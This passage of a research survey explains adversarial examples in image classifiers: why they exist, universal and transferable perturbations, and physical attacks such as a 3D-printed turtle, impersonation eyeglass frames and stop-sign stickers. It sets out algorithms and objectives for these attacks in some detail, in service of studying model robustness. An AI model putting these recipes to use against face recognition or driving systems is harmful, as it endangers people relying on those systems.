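The online journal *Distill* published several replies that year. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled a network but taught a second network nothing useful, which shows that some adversarial examples involve no predictive features. Gabriel Goh found that more robust features had leaked into the version with random labels, but he did not detect leakage in the stricter version. Eric Wallace showed that a network can learn something from another model's wrong labels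 even on unperturbed images, so the original result is less specific to adversarial examples than it seemed. These replies do not overturn the evidence that ordinary attacks often exploit predictive features, and *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) still described the role of those features as debated.

It is also unclear how foreign these patterns are to people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (Menn, Feng and colleagues, 2023) averaged perturbations computed for the same photograph on 270 different networks. A perturbation from one network looks like noise, but the averages often showed the outline of the object in the photograph with light and dark reversed. People shown only the averaged perturbations, with contrast adjusted, picked the right class out of 20 with an average accuracy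 of 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

The recognisable part of each perturbation also lowered accuracy more than the rest did. Four networks that had not contributed to the averages classified 81.8% of the original photographs correctly. When the group applied only the part of each perturbation inside the object's outline, accuracy fell to between 32.2% and 37.0%, depending on the attack. Applying only the part outside the outline lowered it to between 60.6% and 69.0%. These perturbations were averaged over many networks, however, and an attack on one network need not contain a recognisable shape.

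### Superposition

The most recent explanation concerns how a network stores features. Many researchers think of a feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, which are the numbers the layer computes. A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but if most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap. This is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that activating one feature slightly activates those that overlap with it.

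Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 40 other features. An ordinary image that activates two of them at half strength adds 2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the "cat" reading, which the network can learn to ignore. An attacker who activates all 40 at half strength adds 1.0, as much as a real cat might. This sum resembles the linear one, but is over features inside the network instead of pixels.

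Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first tested this on toy models that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct all 100. The rarer the features are in the training data, the more of them the model stores. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data with different degrees of feature rarity, then attacked each with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where the models stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

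Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect by training the toy models on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. The models became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference in an ordinary model was about twice that in a robust one. Some robust models resisted attack better than their amount of superposition would predict, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

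Gorton and Lewis could run only one of the two interventions on a real image classifier, ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in such a network. They compared versions trained against attacks of different strengths. Superposition can't be measured directly in ResNet18 either, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. It rebuilt them more accurately for the more robust versions, as expected if those had less superposition. A robust network might also be easier to rebuild for some other reason, although Gorton and Lewis could not think of one. In a separate test, PGD raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, while the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. This is consistent with attacks working through interference,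 but the ResNet18 results do not show that reducing superposition would make the network safer.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026, first circulated October 2025) tested whether the overlaps predict the attack. They built small networks that sort inputs into classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. They calculated the best perturbation from the angles between the class directions and compared it with the one PGD found. The similarity between the two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

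The group then trained vision transformers, a common kind of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the output. On CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, when this layer had 2 dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted how a perturbation would affect the classes the attack was not targeting, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the wider network, so most of their structure there must have come from something other than these overlaps. The narrowest network was also a poor classifier, correctly labeling 58.7% of unperturbed images, compared with 89.3% for the widest. Stevinson and colleagues report the same trend in interference for ResNet-50 networks, whose accuracy suffered less. They claim that superposition is sufficient to create vulnerability, but say they have not shown that it is necessary.

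### Do people share the weakness?

Elsayed and colleagues (2018) briefly flashed perturbed images at volunteers, who had to choose between two labels. They computed the targeted perturbations against several networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the retina. According to Menn and colleagues, the perturbations reduced people's accuracy by about 10% at viewing times of only 60 to 70 milliseconds. Elsayed's group suggested that such a short glimpse leaves the brain no time to check its first impression, so it works more like a network that passes information in only one direction. The perturbations were large enough to notice on a screen, so the experiment is weak evidence about the faintest attacks.

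Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used smaller changes. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. The photograph did not have to contain a cat, so many choices felt arbitrary. People still picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than the 50% expected by chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. The bias was small, and people still knew what the photograph showed, so the effect was much weaker than misclassification.

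Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found a far larger effect when they computed the perturbations on adversarially trained networks, whereas those computed on ordinary networks hardly altered which category people reported. Although the total change to the image was still small, the perturbations from adversarially trained networks strongly disrupted people's answers and could steer them towards a chosen category. People were nearly as sensitive to these perturbations as the adversarially trained networks themselves.

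Small, well-chosen changes can therefore affect people too, but the changes that work on people differ greatly from those that work on ordinary networks. A perturbation fitted to one ordinary network mostly exploits patterns peculiar to such networks, while robust networks seem to rely on patterns closer to those that people use. The averaged perturbations of Menn and colleagues are consistent with this, since averaging removes what is peculiar to each network and leaves shapes that people recognise.

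### Which explanations are compatible?

The rare-pocket and linear explanations conflict over whether adversarial examples lie in isolated spots or broad regions, and the evidence favours broad regions. The other explanations mostly concern different questions. For a given error rate and data distribution, high-dimensional geometry limits how far away the nearest error can be, but it doesn't determine which patterns cause the errors. The linear account shows how small changes can add up to a large effect. Superposition would explain which directions of change produce that effect, and Stevinson and colleagues present it as a refinement of the linear account.

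The fragile-feature and superposition explanations are harder to tell apart. Gorton and Lewis propose that perturbations contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another, which would explain why a network in the mislabelled-training experiment still learns useful features. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to the pattern in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to how a particular network stores that pattern. On the second account, the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another. Testing this would require changing the amount of superposition in a full-sized classifier without changing its training images, which Gorton and Lewis could not do on ResNet18.

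## Can one perturbation work on many images and many models?

The attacks described so far fit a perturbation to one picture and one model. A universal perturbation fools a model on most of the images an attacker adds it to, so the attacker doesn't have to compute a new one for each picture. A perturbation transfers if it also fools models that the attacker did not use to compute it, which makes it possible to attack a model without having its weights. A perturbation can have either property without the other.

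### One perturbation for many images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single δ that meets two conditions:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for at least a chosen share of images x.

That share is the target fooling rate. Their algorithm starts with δ = 0 and a set of sample images, and builds δ up as follows:

1. Take the next image and add the current δ to it. If the label changes, go on to the following image.
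2. If it doesn't, find the smallest further step that changes the label. (The group used DeepFool for this.)
3. Add that step to δ and project the result back into the budget.
4. After each pass through the set, measure the share of images whose label δ changes. Stop if it has reached the target, and otherwise make another pass.

Suppose each picture has only two pixels and the budget is 10 brightness levels per pixel. The first picture changes label at δ = (6, 2). The second keeps its label under that δ, and the smallest further step that changes it is (2, −4), so δ becomes (8, −2). If changing the third picture's label takes 3 more levels on the first pixel, δ would become (11, −2), which the projection cuts to (10, −2). The third picture may then keep its label, and the first two may have gone back to theirs, so the algorithm usually needs several passes.

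For real photographs, the L∞ budget was 10 levels out of 255, slightly more than the common 8. The group computed each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures, about ten per class, and tested it on 50,000 others. The table gives the percentage of test pictures whose predicted label changed. Rows show the network used to compute the perturbation, and columns show the network attacked.

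| Computed on | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | CaffeNet | VGG-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | **84.0** | 50.5 | 45.5 | 47.0 | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 45.5 | **78.9** | 39.8 | 39.2 | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| VGG-19 | 58.0 | 53.6 | **77.8** | 73.5 | 57.2 | 64.0 |
| VGG-16 | 63.4 | 56.5 | 73.1 | **78.3** | 55.8 | 63.4 |
| CaffeNet | 48.0 | 47.7 | 39.9 | 39.9 | **93.3** | 74.0 |
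| VGG-F | 47.4 | 48.4 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 71.8 | **93.7** |

On its own network, each perturbation changed at least 77.8% of the labels. With an L2 budget of 2,000 on the 0 to 255 scale, about 4% of an average picture's norm, the range was 82.0% to 90.3%. Every rate was within 2.4 points of the rate on the pictures used to compute the perturbation, so the algorithm had not merely fitted its sample. Even 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, were enough for a perturbation that changed the label of more than 30% of test pictures on GoogLeNet. (These rates count every changed label, including those of pictures that the network had already got wrong.)

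The attack is untargeted, but GoogLeNet assigned most of the perturbed images to a few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that these labels occupy large regions of image space.

A network also has many universal perturbations. Going through the sample images in a different order produced a different perturbation, and no two of the five that the group compared had a cosine similarity above 0.1. A defender therefore gains little by learning to recognise one. When the group retrained VGG-F on images carrying any of ten universal perturbations, a newly computed one still fooled it 76.2% of the time, down from 93.7%. Repeating the procedure did not help further.

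### Why one direction works on many images

Universal perturbations are to be expected for a linear classifier with two labels, because the shortest path across its flat boundary has the same direction from every image on one side. A deep network's boundary is curved, so the shortest path could have a different direction from each image. If those directions were unrelated, a perturbation fitted to one image would work little better than random noise on another. Random noise needs an L2 norm of about 20,000 to fool the network on a typical ImageNet picture, ten times the group's limit.

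To see how closely the directions are related, the group computed the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of many pictures on CaffeNet. Such a perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, so its direction shows the boundary's orientation near that picture. They scaled each perturbation to length 1, made it a column of a matrix and computed the matrix's singular values, which show how many independent directions the columns effectively span. The values fell quickly, whereas those for random columns fall slowly, which means that most of the directions lie close to a subspace with few dimensions.

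The group then tested whether this subspace matters for an attack. They kept its 100 most important directions, out of roughly 150,000 possible ones, and drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from within them. This vector fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of images not used to find the subspace. A random vector of the same norm from the whole space fooled it on 10%, and the perturbation from the full algorithm fooled it on 85%. The subspace therefore accounts for part of the effect, and the algorithm's choice of direction within it accounts for much of the rest. The result does not explain why training produces boundaries that line up this way.

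### From one model to another

Szegedy and colleagues had already found in 2013 that perturbations computed for one network can fool another. They computed perturbations for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 units, then tested the altered digits on a second network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them, though it had made no errors under stronger random noise. In the opposite direction the error rate was only 6.6%, so the rate of transfer in one direction can't be inferred from the rate in the other.

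Transfer also depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. In the experiment with two halves of the training digits, the error rate was 5.9% instead of 43% when the group left the perturbations at their original size, an average distortion of 0.062. A search for the smallest perturbation stops just past the first network's boundary, and the second network's boundary may be slightly further out.

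*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found the same on ImageNet, using 100 pictures that five networks all classified correctly. Perturbations with a root mean square below 2 brightness levels fooled the network they were fitted to but transferred poorly. At about 23 levels, roughly 14 times the average in the ostrich experiment, untargeted attacks reduced the other networks' accuracy to between 5% and 39%. Published transfer rates vary even more widely, from a few percent to almost 100% depending on the two models and the dataset, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

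### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

When Liu and colleagues made perturbations to produce a particular wrong label, the other networks gave that label to only 0 to 4% of the pictures, and larger perturbations did not raise that share.

To explain this, they took a photograph of an anemone fish and plotted the label that each network gives as the picture moves along the gradient of VGG-16 and along a random direction at right angles to it. The edge of the "anemone fish" region was in nearly the same place for all five networks. An untargeted attack only has to cross that edge, so a change that crosses it for one network often crosses it for the others. Beyond the edge, the networks' labels differed, especially far from the original picture. Each network gave at most 21 of its 1,000 labels across the whole plane, so most target labels did not appear there at all. This evidence comes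 from one picture, but it is consistent with the success rates.

The same study found that the gradients of different networks are almost at right angles to one another, but in so many dimensions even a slight alignment may be enough for a perturbation to work on more than one network. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026. If the gradients of two networks had a cosine of 0.05, a short step along one would raise the other's loss about 19 times as much as a random step of the same length. One source of this alignment would be fragile features that both networks learned from similar data.

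### Attacking several surrogates at once

An attacker can look for that common part directly by computing a perturbation that fools several surrogates together. Liu and colleagues reasoned that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool one more. For a target label t, their attack solves

minimise −log( Σᵢ αᵢ·pᵢ(x′)ₜ ) + λ·d(x, x′),

where pᵢ(x′)ₜ is the probability that surrogate i gives to the target label, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and λ sets the cost of distortion. (In practice the group set λ to zero and controlled the distortion through the optimiser's step size.) If four equally weighted surrogates give the target probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.7 and the loss is only 0.36. The attack can therefore do well on average while one surrogate still holds out, and the targeted images did fail on some of the surrogates.

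The group held out each of the five networks in turn and attacked it with images computed on the other four. The held-out network now gave the target label to between 11% and 46% of the pictures. The distortion was larger than before, about 30 levels against 23, but most of the gain probably came from the ensemble, since larger perturbations had not helped attacks that used only one surrogate. The three highest rates were for ResNets, each of which still had two other ResNets among its surrogates. Untargeted attacks also improved, and with less distortion, leaving the held-out network with an accuracy of at most 6% at about 17 levels.

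Liu and colleagues also sent their targeted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and label set they did not know. They judged that Clarifai gave a label close to the target to 18% of the images computed on four networks, compared with 2% of those computed on VGG-16 alone. Three years later, *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reported that images computed on four undefended networks fooled eight defended ones 82% of the time on average. Those attacks also smoothed the gradient, so their success cannot be attributed to the ensemble alone.

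A recent benchmark makes these effects easier to separate. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same settings, with 1,000 pictures and an L∞ budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. VGG-16 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the picture. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which divide the picture into tiles and compute how the tiles relate. The figures are the percentages of altered pictures each network got wrong.

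| Untargeted attack | VGG-16 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) on ResNet-50 | 54.6 | 19.4 | 11.9 |
| Ten steps on ResNet-50 | 36.5 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum on ResNet-50 | 57.9 | 28.1 | 14.5 |
| Ten steps with momentum on four convolutional networks | (a surrogate) | 65.3 | 32.2 |

Taking ten steps instead of one raised the success rate on ResNet-50 itself from 49.2% to 99.6%, but transfer got worse because the longer search fits the perturbation more closely to ResNet-50's peculiarities. Momentum counteracts this by adding each new gradient to a running total of earlier ones, so a direction that persists over many steps counts for more than one that appears only once. Using several surrogates has a similar purpose, because a peculiarity of one network is unlikely to help against the other three.

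One perturbation can work on many images and many models if it is computed on enough surrogates. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) computed universal perturbations on CLIP encoders, networks that turn images and captions into comparable lists of numbers. The untargeted version pushes each perturbed image's encoding away from the original's. Computing gradients on every encoder at every step would be slow, so the attack picks a few each time, favouring those it has not yet fooled and those it has rarely tried. With a budget of 12/255, a single perturbation worked across datasets, encoders and tasks, and it transferred better as the pool grew from 16 encoders to 32 and 64.

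### Where transfer breaks down

The clearest obstacle to transfer between models is a difference in architecture. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) compared five ResNets with four vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and found much stronger transfer among the ResNets than from a ResNet to the transformers. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) notes that universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks have limits against transformers. *Off the Rails* (2026) found near-zero transfer between different families of driving planners. Liu and colleagues saw no sign that untargeted examples transfer better between ResNets than to other designs, but all five of their networks were convolutional.

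A better surrogate can close much of this gap. One attack in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues first retrains ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely. Perturbations computed on the retrained network made ViT misclassify 75.3% of images, more than twice the rate achieved with the four-network ensemble. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found, using 36 models, that perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks transferred better than those computed on ordinary ones. Publishing a robust model therefore also gives attackers a better surrogate.

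Adversarial training protects the target network, at least against attacks that aim for a chosen label. Nearly every targeted attack in the benchmark succeeded on at most 0.3% of pictures when the target was adversarially trained. Untargeted attacks had a success rate of around 40%, but much of that is probably ordinary error. The benchmark counts any wrong label as a success, even on a picture the network would have got wrong anyway, and the rate hardly differed between weak attacks and most of the strong ones.

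More surrogates do not always help either. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the random seed. Universal perturbations aimed at a chosen label transferred to new networks about equally well whether computed on one network or seven. These networks may be too similar for an ensemble to improve transfer. Wang and colleagues give the same reason for the weak results of an ensemble built from variants of a single network.

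Gupta and colleagues also applied perturbations to the activations of an internal layer instead of the pixels. These fooled the networks used to compute them but mostly failed on others, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose a network's output is w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the image. A second network with the rotated representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw computes the same output, so any change to the pixels affects both networks equally. But a change δ to the representation shifts the first output by w·δ and the second by w·Qδ. For the most damaging δ and a random rotation in H dimensions, the ratio of the second shift to the first averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√H, or about 0.04 for 512 dimensions. Two networks can therefore give the same output for every image without sharing the internal directions that an attack exploits. The pixel budgets in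 the experiment were very large, from 0.25 to 1.0, so it is weak evidence of how well faint perturbations transfer.

Most transfer studies also make attacks easier, for instance by training the surrogate on the same data as the target. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) cites work in which transfer fell substantially when the two models differed in the source of their data, their architecture or the balance of their classes. Even when the average transfer rate is high, an attacker can't tell from it which images will work. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a 2021 study in which Katzir and Elovici found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial example would fool an unseen model. This matters most to an attacker for whom a failed attempt would have serious consequences.

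## Do adversarial images survive printing and photographing?

In the attacks described so far, the model receives the altered image as a file, with every pixel value exactly as the attacker computed it. When the model gets its images from a camera, the attacker controls only an object in front of the camera, and the printer, lens and surroundings change the pattern before it reaches the model. Many perturbations still fool the model when a printed page is photographed straight on. They usually fail when distance and angle vary, unless the attacker accounted for that variation when computing them.

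### From file to camera

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, divides a physical attack into four steps: computing the perturbation, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and attacking the model. Manufacturing and capture degrade the perturbation.

A printer can produce only some of the colours that an image file can specify, and it reproduces those inexactly. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed and scanned perturbations and found an average error of 22.9 per pixel. Their digital perturbations, which fooled face recognition networks, averaged only 1.7 per pixel over the face. Random errors mostly cancel out in the network's sums, so an error 13 times larger than the perturbation doesn't always destroy it. But if a printer uses the same ink for two nearly identical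 colours, the print loses the difference between them.

A camera has a fixed number of pixels, so a photo taken from farther away captures less of a perturbation's detail. If neighbouring values in the perturbation alternate between +8 and −8, then from far enough away each pair falls on one camera pixel and averages to zero. A block of ten neighbours that are all +8 survives at that distance. Lens blur also averages neighbouring values, so fine patterns vanish before coarse ones. A slanted view squeezes the pattern in one direction and moves its parts onto different pixels, where the network may respond to them differently. Brighter light is less of a problem because it changes neighbouring values together and mostly preserves the differences between them.

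### Photographs of printed pages

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, measured the combined loss from printing and photographing. They computed perturbations for Inception v3 and did nothing to prepare them for printing. They printed clean and altered pictures on an office printer, then photographed the pages with a phone pointed roughly straight at them in normal indoor light. Software used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten the photo and cut out the pictures.

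Their measure, the destruction rate, covers only pictures that the model classifies correctly when clean and wrongly when altered. It is the share of these altered pictures that the model classifies correctly after they are printed and photographed. If 50 altered pictures fool the model and 10 of them no longer do once printed and photographed, the rate is 20%. The table gives the rates in percent for randomly chosen pictures, 102 for each combination of attack and budget.

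| Attack | ε = 16 | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 61.1 |
| FGSM repeated in small steps | 40.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 | 71.7 |
| Small steps towards the least likely label | 72.2 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 82.1 |

The attack that lowered the model's accuracy most on the image files lowered it least on photographs of the printed images. At ε = 16, this attack, which takes small steps towards the least likely label, cut accuracy to 1.0% on the files but only to 60.0% on the photographs. FGSM cut accuracy to about 36% on both, compared with 79.8% on photographs of the clean images. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that attacks with many steps depend on subtle combinations of pixel values, which printing and photographing disturb.

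Testing the digital file first doesn't guarantee that an adversarial image will survive printing and photographing. When researchers kept only images that fooled the model with at least 80% confidence as files, the destruction rate (the share that no longer fooled the model once printed and photographed) fell to 5.1% for FGSM at ε = 16. For the iterative version, it rose from 40.4% to 60.0%.

They also applied distortions digitally, one at a time, to 1,000 pictures. Changes in brightness and contrast stopped fewer than 5% of the examples made with either FGSM or its iterative version from fooling the classifier. Blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped up to 80 or 90% of the examples from iterative attacks.

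The experiment counted any wrong label as a success, even for the attack that targeted a specific label, so it didn't show that an attacker can choose what the camera system reports. It also didn't include steep angles or long distances.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the set-up on six images with an attack that computes its loss from the model's predictions on the printed and photographed images. With budgets between 2 and 16 levels, the attack often reduced accuracy on the photographs to zero, though the same perturbations worked poorly as digital files. Printing was the main obstacle, according to the study. Faint perturbations can therefore still fool a model after printing and photographing, at least when the camera's position hardly changes.

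### The objection from a moving car

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that printed perturbations are mostly harmless because a car camera's view of a sign keeps changing as the car approaches. They altered photographs of stop signs with a budget of 51 brightness levels, more than six times the common 8, and printed them on A4 paper. They then photographed the printouts from 0.5 and 1.5 metres and ran the photos through YOLO, a detector, which is a model that locates objects in a scene as well as labelling them.

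With the repeated small-step attack, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs at 0.5 metres, compared with 65% of the clean ones. At 1.5 metres it detected 27% of the altered signs and 28% of the clean ones, so the attack had almost no effect.

Greater distance did not always weaken the attack. Lu and colleagues also computed FGSM perturbations on a separate sign classifier, which produced coarser patterns, and tested them on 30 signs. YOLO detected 47% of the perturbed signs and 67% of the clean ones at 0.5 metres, compared with 7% and 30% at 1.5 metres. They concluded that each perturbation works best at one distance. A car passes through many distances, so a majority vote over several video frames should give the right answer. When they fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it, the detector rarely mislabelled them. It once reported a "sports ball", but only for two frames.

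The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. YOLO missed 72% of the clean signs at 1.5 metres, so the attack had few correct detections to disrupt. The attack also targeted parts of the detector's output unrelated to the label, which the group acknowledged may have weakened it. Their evidence about angle came from a single poster. The most important limitation is that they computed every perturbation for one fixed view. They therefore asked whether an example could be made that works under most viewing conditions, and said that if not, adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity.

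### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with a method that puts the changes of view inside the optimisation. An ordinary targeted attack raises the probability of the target label for one image. Expectation over transformation (EOT) raises it on average over a set of random transformations, and solves

maximise E_{t∼T} [ log p(y* | t(x′)) − λ·‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ].

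Here y* is the target label, T is the distribution of transformations, such as rotations and changes of brightness, and t is one transformation drawn from it. LAB converts colours to a scale on which equal distances look roughly equal to people. The second term therefore penalises change that is visible after the transformation, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The logarithm makes the attack favour patterns that work consistently across views. With two views, a pattern that gives the target a probability of 0.99 in one and 0.01 in the other has an average log probability of −2.31. A pattern that gives it 0.6 in both has a much better average of −0.51.

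The attacker can't compute the average over every possible view, so EOT estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw K random transformations t₁, …, t_K from T.
2. Apply each one to the current x′ and compute the expression in the brackets.
3. Backpropagate through the classifier and the transformation to get a gradient for x′, and average the K gradients.
4. Move x′ a small step along the average, clip it to legal pixel values, and start again with new transformations.

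For a solid object, x′ is the colour pattern on its surface and t renders the object in a random pose. For a fixed pose, each pixel is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Rendering is slow, so the group used batches of 40 poses and reused up to 32 of them in the next step.

A universal perturbation also has to work on many inputs, but those inputs are different pictures. EOT looks for a change that works on many views of one picture or object, and the group's preliminary tests found that universal perturbations do not survive such changes of view by themselves. (An attacker can combine the two aims, which leads to patches that work in any scene.)

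In simulation, the group altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each to be classified as a random target label, and tested every one under 1,000 random transformations, including rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label 96.4% of the time. For 200 combinations of a 3D model and a target label, the average over random poses was 83.4%, though some combinations had much lower rates.

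They then 3D-printed a turtle with the target class "rifle" and a baseball with the target class "espresso". For these they added random colour errors to T, because the printer's colours varied between prints, and let the brightness range from half to double. In 100 photographs of each object, Inception v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82%, as another wrong class in 16% and as a turtle in 2%. It classified the baseball as espresso in 59%, as another wrong class in 31% and correctly in 10%. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

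This measure is stricter than Kurakin's, since only the chosen label counts as a success. But the test covered two objects and one classifier whose weights the group had, and someone took the photographs while walking around the objects, so the views were not a random sample. The turtle result is also better evidence against the objection about angle than the one about distance, because the simulated camera distances ranged only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a ratio of 1.2, while Lu's two distances differed by a factor of three. Athalye and colleagues note that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, and some of their changes are noticeable.

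### Eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues had already made a physical attack tolerant of small changes, by optimising over real photographs instead of simulated ones. They wanted a pattern on a pair of eyeglass frames that would make a face recognition network mistake the wearer for someone else. To impersonate person c, they solved

minimise Σ_{x∈X} loss(x + δ, c) + κ₁·TV(δ) + κ₂·NPS(δ),

where X is a set of photographs of the wearer and δ is zero outside the frames. At each step they also moved the frames by up to three pixels and turned them by up to four degrees, to allow for the way glasses shift on a face.

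TV, or total variation, measures how sharply neighbouring pixels differ:

TV(δ) = Σ_{i,j} √( (δ_{i,j} − δ_{i+1,j})² + (δ_{i,j} − δ_{i,j+1})² ).

A low value means a smooth pattern, which a camera is more likely to capture and which looks more natural. NPS is the non-printability score. For a pixel of colour q, it is the product of the distances from q to each colour in a list P of printable ones:

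NPS(q) = Π_{p∈P} |q − p|.

If the colour q is on the list, its distance to the matching colour is zero, so the product is zero. The score for δ is the sum of these products over its pixels. To build the list, the group printed a colour chart, photographed it and reduced the result to 30 representative colours.

Three of the authors wore the printed frames, which cost about 22 cents a pair. They tested two networks, one that could recognize 10 people and one that could recognize 143. A dodging attack succeeded if the network gave any wrong name, while an impersonation succeeded only if it gave the name of the randomly assigned target. The figures are percentages of the 30 to 50 photographs taken in each session. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence also exceeded a threshold.

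| Wearer | People known to the network | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 87.9 | 48.5 |
| B | 10 | 97.2 | 88.0 | 75.0 |
| C | 10 | 80.0 | 16.1 | 0 |
| A | 143 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 143 | 100 | 16.2 | 0 |
| C | 143 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Dodging was much more reliable than impersonation, where success depended on the wearer and the target. Wearer C could not dodge the smaller network with normal frames, so his figures for that network come from larger frames that covered 10% of the picture. Of the ten people that network was trained to recognize, only he wore glasses in the training photographs, and the researchers suspected that the network had come to associate glasses with him. Plain glasses might therefore have caused some of the errors in the other dodging results, and the baseline photographs don't rule this out because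 they showed the wearers without frames.

The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads only slightly. These conditions are closer to those of a camera at an office door than one in a street. *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, a 2019 follow-up by Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, claims more robust and less conspicuous frames.

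### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested the wider range of distances that matters for a car. Their objective resembles EOT, with the non-printability score added and a mask that confines the change to the sign. They averaged over real photographs of signs as well as simulated changes, because they thought simulation alone might miss physical effects. (Athalye and colleagues replied that collecting photographs for every object is expensive and that the method has no obvious extension to solid shapes.)

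In the laboratory test, the group photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the target label to the altered sign and the correct label to a clean one photographed from the same position. This rule excludes errors the classifier would have made anyway.

A classifier trained on US signs labeled a full-size poster of a subtly altered stop sign as "Speed Limit 45", the attack's target, from all 15 positions. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign also succeeded from all 15 positions, and stickers resembling graffiti succeeded from 10. Four of the five failures with the graffiti stickers were at 5 feet, the closest distance. A similar sticker attack on a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, succeeded from 12 positions. Some of these successes were narrow.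 At 5 feet and 45 degrees, the first classifier assigned the sign with black and white stickers a probability of 0.37 for the target and 0.31 for "Stop".

For the drive-by test, the group filmed the sign from a car that approached from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame. The poster produced the target label in all sampled frames. The black and white stickers did so in 84.8% of frames on the first classifier, and the stickers made for the second classifier did so in 87.5%. Taking a majority vote over frames, as Lu and colleagues proposed, would therefore not have corrected the error.

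However, Eykholt and colleagues cropped the sign out of every picture by hand. With roughly random crops, the stickers produced the target label less often, in 70% of cases on the first classifier and 60% on the second, although the label was still wrong in at least 90% of cases. A car's camera system has to find a sign before it can label it, and the study did not test a detector. The group also did not control the light, drove only on a straight road, and used the weights of both classifiers.

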